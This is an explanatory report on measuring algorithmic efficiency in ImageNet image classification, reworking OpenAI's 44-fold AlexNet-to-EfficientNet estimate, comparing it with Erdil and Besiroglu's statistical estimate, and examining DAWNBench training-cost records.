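# Measuring algorithmic progress in image recognition, and whether it holds for the rest of AI

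## What algorithmic efficiency means and why image recognition is used to measure it

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It improves when researchers find a better network design or training procedure, regardless of whether chips get faster. Much of the evidence on how fast it improves comes from image classification, the task of naming the main object in a photograph. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet set a new standard on that task, and later networks have matched its accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. This report covers how fast that fraction is shrinking and whether the same rate holds for the rest of AI.

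Published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress in image recognition disagree. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in the OpenAI study *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that a 2019 network could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation, and estimated that the computation needed had halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated a halving every nine months. Over ten years, a 16-month halving time compounds to a saving of about 180-fold and a nine-month one to about 10,000-fold, so it matters what each pair of researchers counted and how.

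### The task and the dataset

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted by hand into some 22,000 noun categories. From 2010 a group of researchers ran a yearly public contest on part of it, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they built the contest. From 2012 they kept the classification data unchanged, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking a model during development, and 100,000 test images whose labels they kept secret. The images are divided into 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. Researchers who write "ImageNet" usually mean this subset, and the word has that meaning from here on. Workers on an online marketplace for small tasks voted on the labels, and when the organisers checked 1,500 test images themselves, they found only five errors.

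Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first guess is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. Papers often report the error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy. The contest ranked entries mainly by top-5 error, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Top-5 scoring is used because each photograph has only one label, even when it shows several things, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains. If a photograph of a dog on a sofa is labelled "dog", a model that answers "sofa" has still named something in the picture.

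*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented AlexNet, a convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image) with 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hernandez and Brown use "AlexNet-level accuracy" to mean 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which is roughly what a modern copy of the network scores. The original paper reported 83.0%. Some of the gap may come from testing, because Hernandez and Brown tested models on a single central crop of each picture, which not every original paper did.

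Accuracy alone is a flawed measure of algorithmic progress, partly because equal gains in accuracy can reflect very different reductions in error. Going from 89% to 94% cuts the error by a little under half, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% cuts it about 500-fold. A record accuracy may also owe as much to a bigger computer as to a better idea. For classic problems such as sorting a list, computer scientists can work out on paper how the number of steps grows with the length of the list, and rank algorithms by that. Nobody can do the same for a neural network learning to recognise dogs, but researchers can hold the accuracy constant and measure the computation needed to reach it.

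### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, in one training run. During the forward pass, the network produces predictions from an image. During the backward pass, the training program calculates, layer by layer, how each parameter contributed to the error, so that it can adjust them all slightly. An epoch is one run through the whole training set, and most networks need many epochs.

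The backward pass requires two calculations at each layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the error signal that goes back to the layer before. Each costs about as much as the forward pass did. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore charges three forward passes for every image:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of images × number of epochs

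Hernandez and Brown counted 0.77 billion FLOP per image and 90 epochs for AlexNet. Multiplying 0.77 billion by 3, by 1.28 million images and by 90 epochs gives 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. (Their printed formula omits the 3, but their totals include it.) OpenAI's summary of the study expresses the same quantity as 3.1 teraflop/s-days, which is what a machine performing a trillion operations a second would complete in 3.1 days.

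Erdil and Besiroglu use 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for the same network, nearly twice as much. The most likely reason is a difference in how operations are counted. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Some tools count that pair as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two. The choice doesn't affect the ratio between two networks' compute, as long as both were counted the same way.

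Many papers give too little detail for a count of operations. The fallback is to work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation rate

Epoch AI defines the utilisation rate as the speed chips reach in practice divided by their peak speed, which is the manufacturer's figure. The rate is always below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model trained for about 2,500 chip-days on processors with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second each. An assumed utilisation rate of 0.3 gives a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

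The weak point of this method is the assumed utilization rate of 0.3. OpenAI usually assumed 0.33 when it surveyed large training runs in 2018. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs spread over many chips, and its guide reports a range of 30–75% from its earlier tests of convolutional networks on single chips. Assuming 0.3 when the true rate is 0.5 underestimates the compute by 40%. If compute needs halve every nine months, that error equals six or seven months of progress. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when a paper gives enough detail to do so.

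By either method, the figure covers only the final training run, leaving out failed runs and earlier experiments. Hernandez and Brown point out that this can understate or overstate progress. Some improvements make a network much easier to tune, which spares researchers many failed runs but barely reduces the compute used in the final one. Architecture search, in which a program tries many designs, has the opposite effect, because the winning design may take little compute to train even though the search for it took a lot.

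### From a saving to a rate

The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to fall by half. If that compute falls eightfold over three years, it has halved three times, so the halving time is twelve months. This is also the doubling time of efficiency, because an algorithm that needs half the compute is twice as efficient.

A halving time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T). For nine months that is 2^(12/9), or about 2.52, so a method from one year later needs about 40% of the compute. Forecasters often prefer logarithms, which can be added from year to year instead of multiplied. In logarithms, the same rate is about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), or 0.92 natural-log points a year. The second figure means growth of about 152% a year, though it is easy to misread as 92%.

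Doubling times also allow comparisons between unrelated fields. OpenAI lists about ten months for DNA sequencing, two years for transistor density (the trend behind Moore's law) and six years for solar energy.

### What belongs to the algorithm

The price of training a given classifier falls because algorithms improve, chips get faster, cloud companies cut their rates, and engineers learn to keep the chips busier. A price in dollars reflects all of these changes, as Hernandez and Brown note, and a training time in hours reflects most of them. Counting the FLOP used in training removes the effect of faster chips and cheaper rental.

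More data and more spending can raise accuracy without making any method more efficient. A laboratory that buys a hundred times as many chips may break a record with an old design. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy on a fixed dataset excludes both effects.

Algorithmic progress cannot be separated perfectly from hardware progress. Hernandez and Brown do not count lower-precision arithmetic or better-written chip routines, though many people would call both software progress. Some designs also do well partly because they suit the hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu mention networks that rely on large matrix multiplications, which many processors can carry out in parallel. Such a network might have offered little before anyone had those processors, so the choice to credit the algorithm or the chip seems somewhat arbitrary.

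Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a laboratory uses 100 times as many FLOP as it did in 2012, and its methods need a tenth of the FLOP for the same result, its effective compute has grown 1,000-fold. OpenAI compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown interpret it more strictly, as the number of FLOP it would have taken to bring the models of 2012 to the current level of performance by enlarging them, with more compute, more parameters, the extra data they would need and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

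That thought experiment is close to what other researchers call a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's compute would have to grow to match a newer method's performance. This factor equals the saving at AlexNet-level accuracy when the new method beats the old one by the same factor at every scale, but that need not happen. In Hernandez and Brown's runs, VGG-11, a network from 2014, needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so it counts as a step backwards at that target. But it went on to reach 86.8% top-5 accuracy, far above anything AlexNet reached in its 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown did not test how much compute an enlarged AlexNet would have needed to match that, and the amount might be enormous. An efficiency gain whose size changes with the amount of compute is a scale-dependent gain.

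### Three ways to measure it

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a target accuracy and find the method that reaches it with the least compute. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of well-known networks on ImageNet, counted the FLOP each had used by the time it passed AlexNet's accuracy, and noted which network had needed the fewest at each date. This approach requires no theory of how accuracy depends on compute, but the result depends on the target chosen. If the target is low, old networks soon reach it with more computing power, and better algorithms look unimportant. If it is high, an old network may never reach it, and the measured saving has no limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the choice of target can change the measured rate of progress by around a factor of ten.

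Researchers can also measure progress by analysing published results, without running new experiments. Erdil and Besiroglu assembled 124 ImageNet models and fitted an equation in which a model's accuracy depends on its training compute, its number of training images and its year. If a model from 2018 does better than a model from 2014 with the same compute and data, they attribute the difference to the year, which stands in for better algorithms. They then compare the effects of year and compute to estimate how much extra compute would have improved accuracy as much as a year of progress did. This method uses models at every level of accuracy, so it does not require choosing a single target. However, the result depends on the form of the equation, and it is hard to separate several influences that rose together over the decade using only 124 models, most of them recent.

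Researchers cannot tell from either design which idea produced the gain. To find out, they need a controlled experiment in which they change a single component of a network, hold compute and data constant, and train it again. Andrej Karpathy did something like this in 2022 with a network from 1989 that read handwritten digits. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he added modern techniques step by step and cut the error rate by more than half without extra compute or data. Such experiments provide the best evidence about causes, but the gains from individual components cannot simply be multiplied to get the total, because components interact. For example, Hernandez and Brown tried to train a later network, ShuffleNet, without batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, and could not get it to learn at all. This makes it hard to say how much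 of ShuffleNet's efficiency is due to batch normalisation.

### Why ImageNet

All of these designs need many methods, spread over many years, that attempted exactly the same task, and ImageNet has them. More than fifty institutions entered the contest in its first five years. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% with AlexNet in 2012, then to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person gets about 5% wrong. Every team had the same training images and the same hidden test, so the error did not fall because the test got easier.

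Image recognition models are also unusually easy to obtain. PyTorch, a free programming library, includes working versions of many well-known networks and suggested settings for training them. Hernandez and Brown took most of their models from PyTorch, which allowed a small team to retrain networks from seven years of research. When they looked for similar models in translation and games, they found only a few pairs of systems to compare.

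ImageNet is both convenient and untypical because researchers put a great deal of effort into it and agree that progress on it was large. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that this was true of every task they measured. They expected similar rates of progress on other tasks of that kind, but thought the same techniques might yield only small gains on problems without that history, including certain reasoning tasks. They left that question open.

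## OpenAI's 2020 measurement: matching AlexNet with 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown compared 16 image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed the least compute to train to AlexNet's accuracy, 44 times less than AlexNet itself. Several choices in how they made the comparison could have changed that figure by a factor of two or more.

### Training every network to the same mark

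They wrote little of the code themselves, supplementing PyTorch's example models with public re-implementations of MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which other programmers had coded and trained again. They also kept most of PyTorch's suggested settings. They trained each network on batches of 256 images for up to 90 epochs. The learning rate, which controls how much the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch, started at 0.1 for most networks and at 0.01 for two older designs, GoogLeNet and VGG. It fell by a factor of 1,000 over the run. For AlexNet, they kept the original paper's schedule, which cut the rate tenfold every 30 epochs.

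Hernandez and Brown checked PyTorch's suggested learning rate settings on one network, ResNet-18, by trying three starting rates and three total reductions. The suggested values did best. The researchers did little other tuning.

Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet for its full 90 epochs and took its final accuracy as the target. For every other network, they counted compute only up to the epoch in which it first reached that accuracy. Six networks, including AlexNet, held the record for lowest compute at some point. The table below combines their measurements with the publication dates in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of records that the company opened alongside the study.

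| Network | Date | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion operations per image | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from fewer operations per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
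| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The total saving is the saving per image multiplied by the saving in passes through the data. GoogLeNet does 2.6 times as much work per image as AlexNet, which gives it a per-image saving of 0.38, but it needed so few passes that it still used less compute in total. The ShuffleNets do very little work per image but needed more passes. EfficientNet-b0 does about half of AlexNet's work per image and needed only four passes. SqueezeNet, which never held the record, does about as much work per image as EfficientNet-b0 but needed 53 passes. Its final accuracy is only 80.6%, barely above the target, and a network learns slowly as it nears its own limit.

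Some famous networks do badly on this test. ResNet-50 can reach 92.9% top-5 accuracy, but it needed almost twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet to reach 79.1%. Wide ResNet-50, an enlarged version, needed more compute than AlexNet. These networks are larger than they need to be to reach 79.1%. Researchers designed MobileNet and ShuffleNet, by contrast, to be small enough to run on phones.

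According to Hernandez and Brown, most researchers found the gains surprisingly large and regular. "Regular" seems too strong a word for six data points. None of the networks they tested set a new record for 31 months after GoogLeNet, and then two did within eleven weeks.

### Redoing the sums

At the start of the trend, AlexNet took 2.66 × 10^17 operations to train, before rounding. By the same formula, EfficientNet-b0, at the end of the trend, took 5.99 × 10^15 operations (four epochs at 0.39 billion operations per image), which is 44.4 times less.

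Hernandez and Brown list these totals in their appendix as 266.1 and 6.0 "teraflop/s-days", but one teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^16 operations, which would make the totals about 86 times too large. The figures do fit a unit of 10^15 operations, with the factor of 3 for the backward pass included, so the column is probably mislabeled. OpenAI's list of records has the correct values, 3.1 and 0.069 teraflop/s-days. The error affects every network equally, so it doesn't change the ratio.

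Hernandez and Brown counted operations with THOP, a free PyTorch tool that counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. The current documentation, *pytorch-OpCounter*, labels the tool's output "macs", short for multiply-accumulates. The page for an early release lists similar numbers under "FLOPs", which may be why the study uses that word. In *pytorch count flops* (2019), a programmer compared THOP with a counter that tallies individual operations on the processor, and had to double THOP's figures to make the two agree.

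By the stricter count, AlexNet took about 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP and EfficientNet-b0 about 1.2 × 10^16. OpenAI had used the stricter count two years earlier in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of large training runs. The survey gives a total of 4.7 × 10^17 for AlexNet, the same figure that Erdil and Besiroglu use. It also estimates from the hardware that two graphics cards running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed would have performed about 5 × 10^17 operations.

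The counts for both networks use the same unit, as the 44-fold ratio requires. This was worth checking because the EfficientNet figure came from the EfficientNet paper rather than the tool. A separate counting program, *flops-counter.pytorch* (2018), gives similar figures in multiply-accumulates per image, 0.72 billion for AlexNet and 0.41 billion for EfficientNet-b0. Using these counts would make the saving about 40-fold.

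A 44-fold saving is 5.46 halvings. AlexNet and EfficientNet came out 84 months apart, so the compute needed halved every 15.4 months on average. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months but don't show the calculation. They may have fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all six record holders, which gives 15.8 months, or done something similar. The rate doesn't depend on EfficientNet, since the 25-fold saving that ShuffleNet v2 had achieved by June 2018 gives 15.7 months. A doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have yielded only an 11-fold gain over the full seven years.

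### How easily the number moves

AlexNet reached 78.8% top-5 accuracy after 62 of its 90 training epochs, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped at epoch 62, the measured reduction in compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. They saw no way to correct for this without making the measurement much harder to explain, so they kept the 44-fold figure and reported the problem in a footnote.

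The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect. Under the usual schedule, the rate stays high for 30 epochs and then drops tenfold, and accuracy jumps when it drops. Many of the newer networks passed AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, whatever their design. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. The change had little effect on final accuracy but often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

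The table shows how much the measured savings could depend on this. If GoogLeNet had crossed the line at epoch 31 instead of epoch 8, its saving would have been only 1.1-fold. ShuffleNet v2's saving would have been 16-fold instead of 25-fold.

Smoothing the schedule was probably the right decision, because when many different networks finish at the same moment, the test is measuring the schedule rather than the networks. But AlexNet kept its stepped schedule, and Hernandez and Brown do not report how it would have done with a smooth one. If it had reached its final accuracy sooner, every saving in the table would be smaller.

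Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet-b0's designers, supplied the data points from its training record, so its result came from a different set of runs than the others. Tan also ran an extra experiment that shortened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, from the usual five epochs to one. With the usual warm-up, the network would still have been warming up after four epochs. Four epochs is also a small enough count that rounding matters. The saving would have been 36-fold at five epochs and 59-fold at three.

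Errors affect the halving time less than the total saving, because the halving time depends on the logarithm of the saving. A 30-fold gain over the same seven years implies a halving every 17 months, and a 22-fold gain, half the measured figure, implies one every 19 months. The saving would have to be overstated fourfold, the top of the range for the learning-rate effect, for the halving time to reach 24 months, the pace of Moore's law. A forecaster can therefore be more confident in a halving time of one to two years than in the 44-fold figure.

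### A harder target, and the cost of running a network

A rate measured at one accuracy might not hold at another. To check, Hernandez and Brown made what they call a shallow investigation at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9% top-5. EfficientNet-b1, the next size up from b0, took 71 epochs to reach that accuracy. They estimated a tenfold saving in compute and a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised by how close that was to the 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy.

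OpenAI's numbers are hard to reproduce. The paper that introduced ResNet-50 appeared in December 2015, about three and a half years before EfficientNet, so a tenfold reduction means the compute needed halved every 12 or 13 months. OpenAI dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, which would make it about 16 months. The tenfold reduction also doesn't match OpenAI's own compute figures, which are 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a 23-fold reduction.

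A likely explanation is that someone left the factor of 3 out of the EfficientNet-b1 entry. Its 0.75 teraflop/s-days, spread over 71 epochs, is about 0.7 billion operations per image. If that included the backward pass, the forward pass would take only 0.24 billion, less than the smaller b0 needs. The ResNet-50 entry does seem to include the factor. Restoring it for EfficientNet-b1 gives about a 7.6-fold saving in compute, or a halving every 14 months from December 2015.

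That still supports the main conclusion that the rate is not wildly different at the higher accuracy. But the evidence comes from only two networks, and the close agreement between 16 and 17 months looks like luck.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how the halving time in their own statistical model changes with the target accuracy. It is 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy, 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.7 months at 88%. Almost all of the tenfold variation they warn about comes in the last few points, close to the best accuracy anyone had achieved. Moving the target from AlexNet's accuracy to ResNet-50's would be a poor test of whether the target matters, because the halving time changes little between them.

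Hernandez and Brown also looked at inference, the use of a network after training, which takes only a forward pass for each image. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy five years later with 18 times fewer operations per image, a halving every 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 after three and a half years with ten times fewer, a halving every 13 months. The ShuffleNet in the table above saves only 5.5-fold per image, so the 18-fold figure presumably belongs to a smaller version. The network that takes the least compute to run may not take the least to train, because a very small network can need many epochs. Hernandez and Brown suggest that training and inference efficiency may improve at similar rates, but note that they had far fewer data points for inference.

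### Which ideas produced the saving

Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to batch normalisation, residual connections, sparsity, architecture search and better scaling. They ran only a few experiments to separate their effects. Otherwise they relied on the claims of the networks' designers, who, they note, have a reason to stress whatever is new in their own work.

Batch normalisation has the most impressive figure. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, reported that it cut the computation needed to match an earlier network, Inception, by a factor of 14. Hernandez and Brown attribute "some meaningful portion" of the gains to it but don't say how much.

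Sparsity means connecting each unit in a layer to only some of the incoming signals, which saves multiplications. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, so Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold saving. ShuffleNet's designers took the idea further. Dividing ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold saving by 4.3 leaves a 5.8-fold saving for batch normalisation and residual connections together. Residual connections are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The only evidence for crediting them is that ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both have them. Hernandez and Brown attribute the final factor of 1.8, from 25 to 44, to the automated search that produced EfficientNet.

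The factors necessarily multiply to roughly the right total, because Hernandez and Brown got the 5.8 by dividing 25 by 4.3. The 5.8 is also hard to reconcile with the 14-fold gain for batch normalisation alone, though the two figures come from different networks and targets.

Hernandez and Brown class GoogLeNet among the designs from before batch normalisation and chose its learning rate accordingly. But the standard building block in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* includes batch normalisation. The version that Hernandez and Brown ran may have included it too, though this is only a suspicion, because PyTorch's programmers may have changed the code since the study. If it did, part of the 4.3-fold saving came from batch normalisation, and the record for 2014 depends on a technique that Ioffe and Szegedy published in 2015.

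The case for scaling is stronger because Hernandez and Brown tested it. They made ResNet-50 shallower and narrower and gave it smaller images, following EfficientNet's rule for resizing a network. The smaller version reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute, which would have put it slightly ahead of GoogLeNet. ResNet is therefore missing from the list of records partly because of the sizes its designers chose to publish, and this may also partly explain the long gap between 2014 and 2017.

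The 1.8-fold gain credited to architecture search may not be due to the search alone, because EfficientNet-b0 also differs from ShuffleNet in size and training.

### Is 44 an underestimate?

Hernandez and Brown believe that 44 is too low, perhaps by a great deal. Underestimating the efficiency gain would also make their estimate of effective compute too low, because they multiply the efficiency gain by the growth in physical compute to get a 7.5-million-fold rise between 2012 and 2018.

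Hernandez and Brown's main argument is that the measurement leaves out the progress that makes a capability possible for the first time. No earlier system had been as accurate as AlexNet, and matching it by enlarging the methods of 2011 would have taken much more compute. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so it doesn't count that saving. Every later first involves a similar saving. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for instance, played Go at a level no program had reached, and they guess that enlarging DQN, an earlier program for playing Atari games, to the same level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Far enough back, the only available method was to try every possibility, which for many tasks would never finish. Hernandez and Brown infer that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards, and suggest that new capabilities might represent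 100-fold or more in algorithmic progress.

AlexNet was fairly clearly a large step. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), it beat the competing models of 2012 by about 11 percentage points, while those competitors were still within a point or two of the winning error from 2010. Methods improving that slowly might need enormous compute to gain another 11 points, if they could do so at all. Hernandez and Brown did not try to estimate how much.

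AlexNet's own leap came at the start of the period from 2012 to 2019, so leaving it out cannot make the rate for that period too low. The 44-fold figure does leave out gains at higher accuracies after 2012, where an enlarged AlexNet might have needed far more than 44 times the compute of a newer network. This omission matters for measuring how much the best methods improved, but not for someone who only wants AlexNet's accuracy.

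If the older method can be anything, including trying every possibility, the argument can also produce a saving of any size. Hernandez and Brown concede that some comparisons of this kind yield "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning". They recommend plotting how an older method's performance grows with compute and extending the curve, which would at least base the estimate on data. They did not use such a curve for their 100-fold figure.

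Later evidence from language models supports the direction of their claim. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), better algorithms have produced gains of tens of thousands of times for developers with the largest compute budgets, and far smaller gains for small developers. If image recognition behaves similarly, measuring progress against a target that a 2012 computer could reach will miss most of the gain.

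Hernandez and Brown also give smaller reasons why the 44-fold figure may understate progress. AlexNet's designers had tuned their network for AlexNet's accuracy, while the designers of later networks had tuned theirs for much higher targets. More tuning could only have improved the later results. They also believe their copy of AlexNet began training from better starting values than the original, which would have reduced the compute the baseline needed. Finally, several re-implementations of newer networks fell short of their published accuracy, so they may have understated how well those networks could perform. The copy of MobileNet v2, for example, reached 68.5% top-1 accuracy, while its designers had reported 72.0%.

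Erdil and Besiroglu add that old networks benefit from newer software libraries when retrained. This objection is weaker here because most of the improvements they have in mind make chips run the same operations faster, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations.

However, the figure of 44 could also be too high, because the last third of AlexNet's training was unproductive and its learning rate was lowered in steps. At AlexNet's level of accuracy, the known errors include some that make the estimate too high and some that make it too low, and there is little reason to think the true saving is many times larger. The argument that 44 is a large underestimate applies to higher levels of accuracy.

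### What became of the public tracker

When it published the study, OpenAI said it would keep a public list of the most efficient methods. Its researchers expected that they had missed some existing efficiency records, and asked others to send them in. They hoped the list would draw attention to good work done on small budgets, often at universities, and to methods worth trying at larger scale. Scientists at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities had already called a year earlier for researchers to judge models by efficiency as well as accuracy, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* noted at the launch.

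The tracker was a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had two targets for ImageNet, the accuracies of AlexNet and ResNet-50, and two for English–French translation. To claim a record, a researcher had to edit the tables and attach the calculation. For the image targets, OpenAI allowed only ImageNet as training data, though a program could alter the images automatically to add variety.

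Nobody seems to have added a new record to the list. OpenAI created the page on 13 April 2020 and last changed it on 1 June. A copy from 2025 contains only OpenAI's own entries, and the folder for other people's calculations holds only a placeholder file. EfficientNet-b0 is still at the top of the AlexNet table, but we can't tell from the list whether it is still the most efficient network.

This is a pity, because an active tracker would have revealed any slowdown in their trend. Hernandez and Brown wrote that if efficiency began to improve only about twofold every five years, it would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

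OpenAI later had far more success with a contest. *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an eight-week competition that drew over 2,000 submissions from more than 1,000 people. Entrants had ten minutes on eight high-end chips to train a language model that, together with its code, fitted into 16 megabytes. The model that best predicted unseen text won. The organisers measured performance under fixed limits on time, hardware and size, whereas Hernandez and Brown had measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A time limit on given chips also rewards fast code, which a count of operations ignores. Other researchers have continued to use the original approach, but without a tracker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a search for language models that match the capability of earlier ones with less training compute.

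## Company speed and cost records: DAWNBench, MLPerf and data selection

Companies that sell chips or cloud computing report how long a training run took or what it cost, often as a record in a public contest. They rarely report how many operations it took. Hernandez and Brown cite one such record alongside their own measurements. They report that the cost of training a classifier to roughly ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the FLOP needed for that accuracy fell tenfold. The contest's records don't support splitting the drop in cost into a factor of ten from algorithms and a factor of 18 from everything else.

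### The DAWNBench contest

The record comes from DAWNBench, which Stanford University's DAWN research project opened in November 2017. According to the project's *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017), most existing tests measured how fast a system processed a batch of images, which is a poor guide to how soon it produces a good model. In *DAWNBench*, Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues give an example from CIFAR10, a dataset of small images. Batches of 32 images gave the best accuracy in the fewest epochs, and batches of 2,048 gave the most images per second. Batches of 256 came within half a percentage point of the best accuracy in about half the time.

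The organisers fixed only the task and the target, which for ImageNet was 93% top-5 accuracy on the validation images. Entrants could use any network, software or hardware. For the cost ranking, the organisers calculated the cost of every run at ordinary cloud prices. They excluded spot instances, the spare machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount, because their prices were too volatile.

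DAWNBench stopped taking entries on 27 March 2020, after its organisers had helped set up a successor, MLPerf. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used DAWNBench for its figures on the cost of ImageNet training and directed readers to MLPerf for anything later.

### What went into the fall to $12.60

Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 run to September 2017, two months before the contest opened. The final results table in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* dates it to September 2018. The printed year is probably a mistake, because Hernandez and Brown also write that the run came less than a year after the contest was announced, which fits 2018.

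The starting figure of $2,323 is less certain. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) puts the cost of the organisers' best opening entry at $1,112.64. The fall from there to $12.60 is a factor of 88, less than half the factor of 184 obtained by starting from $2,323. The organisers made opening runs with two software libraries, so $2,323 may be the cost of the more expensive run.

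The $1,112.64 run took 244 hours on a server with eight K80 graphics chips, according to Stanford DAWN's full list of entries. Google's $12.60 run took 2 hours 45 minutes on a Cloud TPU, a machine built around Google's own AI chip. The hourly price barely changed, from $4.56 to $4.60, so the entire 88-fold fall in cost came from finishing sooner.

Part of the speed-up came from using a smaller network. The organisers had trained ResNet-152, while Google trained ResNet-50, which has a third as many layers. Both networks appeared in the same 2015 paper, so choosing the smaller one in 2018 was hardly an advance in algorithms. The K80 was also an older chip. The entries don't show how much the network and the chip each contributed.

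The causes of the later part of the fall are easier to separate, because Google entered ResNet-50 on a Cloud TPU three times in 2018. The run cost $82.07 in March, $58.53 in April and $12.60 in September, a 6.5-fold fall. Petrik attributes the April improvement to a newer version of TensorFlow, Google's programming library. Google Cloud (2018) then claimed to have cut the training time from 8.9 to 3.5 hours by adopting two changes to the training procedure from another contest entry. The rest of the table below is calculated from the listed times and prices.

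| Change between March and September 2018 | Before | After | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version of TensorFlow | 12.4 hours | 8.9 hours | 1.4-fold |
| New training procedure | 8.9 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.5-fold |
| Further changes, cause not given | 3.5 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.3-fold |
| Lower hourly price | $6.60 | $4.60 | 1.4-fold |

Only the 2.5-fold reduction is clearly algorithmic, and it is a vendor's figure. It is separate from the tenfold fall in FLOP that Hernandez and Brown report, which came from replacing ResNet-50 with EfficientNet-b1. Google's $12.60 run still used ResNet-50, so the 184-fold fall in cost includes none of that tenfold saving, and dividing one by the other does not measure hardware improvement.

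In April 2018 Google entered AmoebaNet-D, a new network found by a search program, in DAWNBench and cut the training cost from $58.53 to $49.30, a factor of 1.19. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) reports that the TPU ran at 45% of its peak speed on ResNet-50 but only 31% on AmoebaNet. If those rates held throughout both runs, AmoebaNet needed about 1.7 times fewer operations, and the chip's lower utilisation offset most of that saving.

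The contest's pricing rule matters as much as some of these technical changes. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, describes the entry from fast.ai, a small non-profit research lab. His team paid about $25 to rent a discounted spot machine, but the official table lists the same run at $72.40. Google advertised its improved procedure for $25 at normal prices, or $7.50 on machines it could reclaim at any moment. The last DAWNBench cost record, set in March 2020 at ordinary prices, was $7.43, nearly the same price that a customer willing to risk interruption could apparently have had in mid-2018.

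### Fewer operations, or the same operations faster

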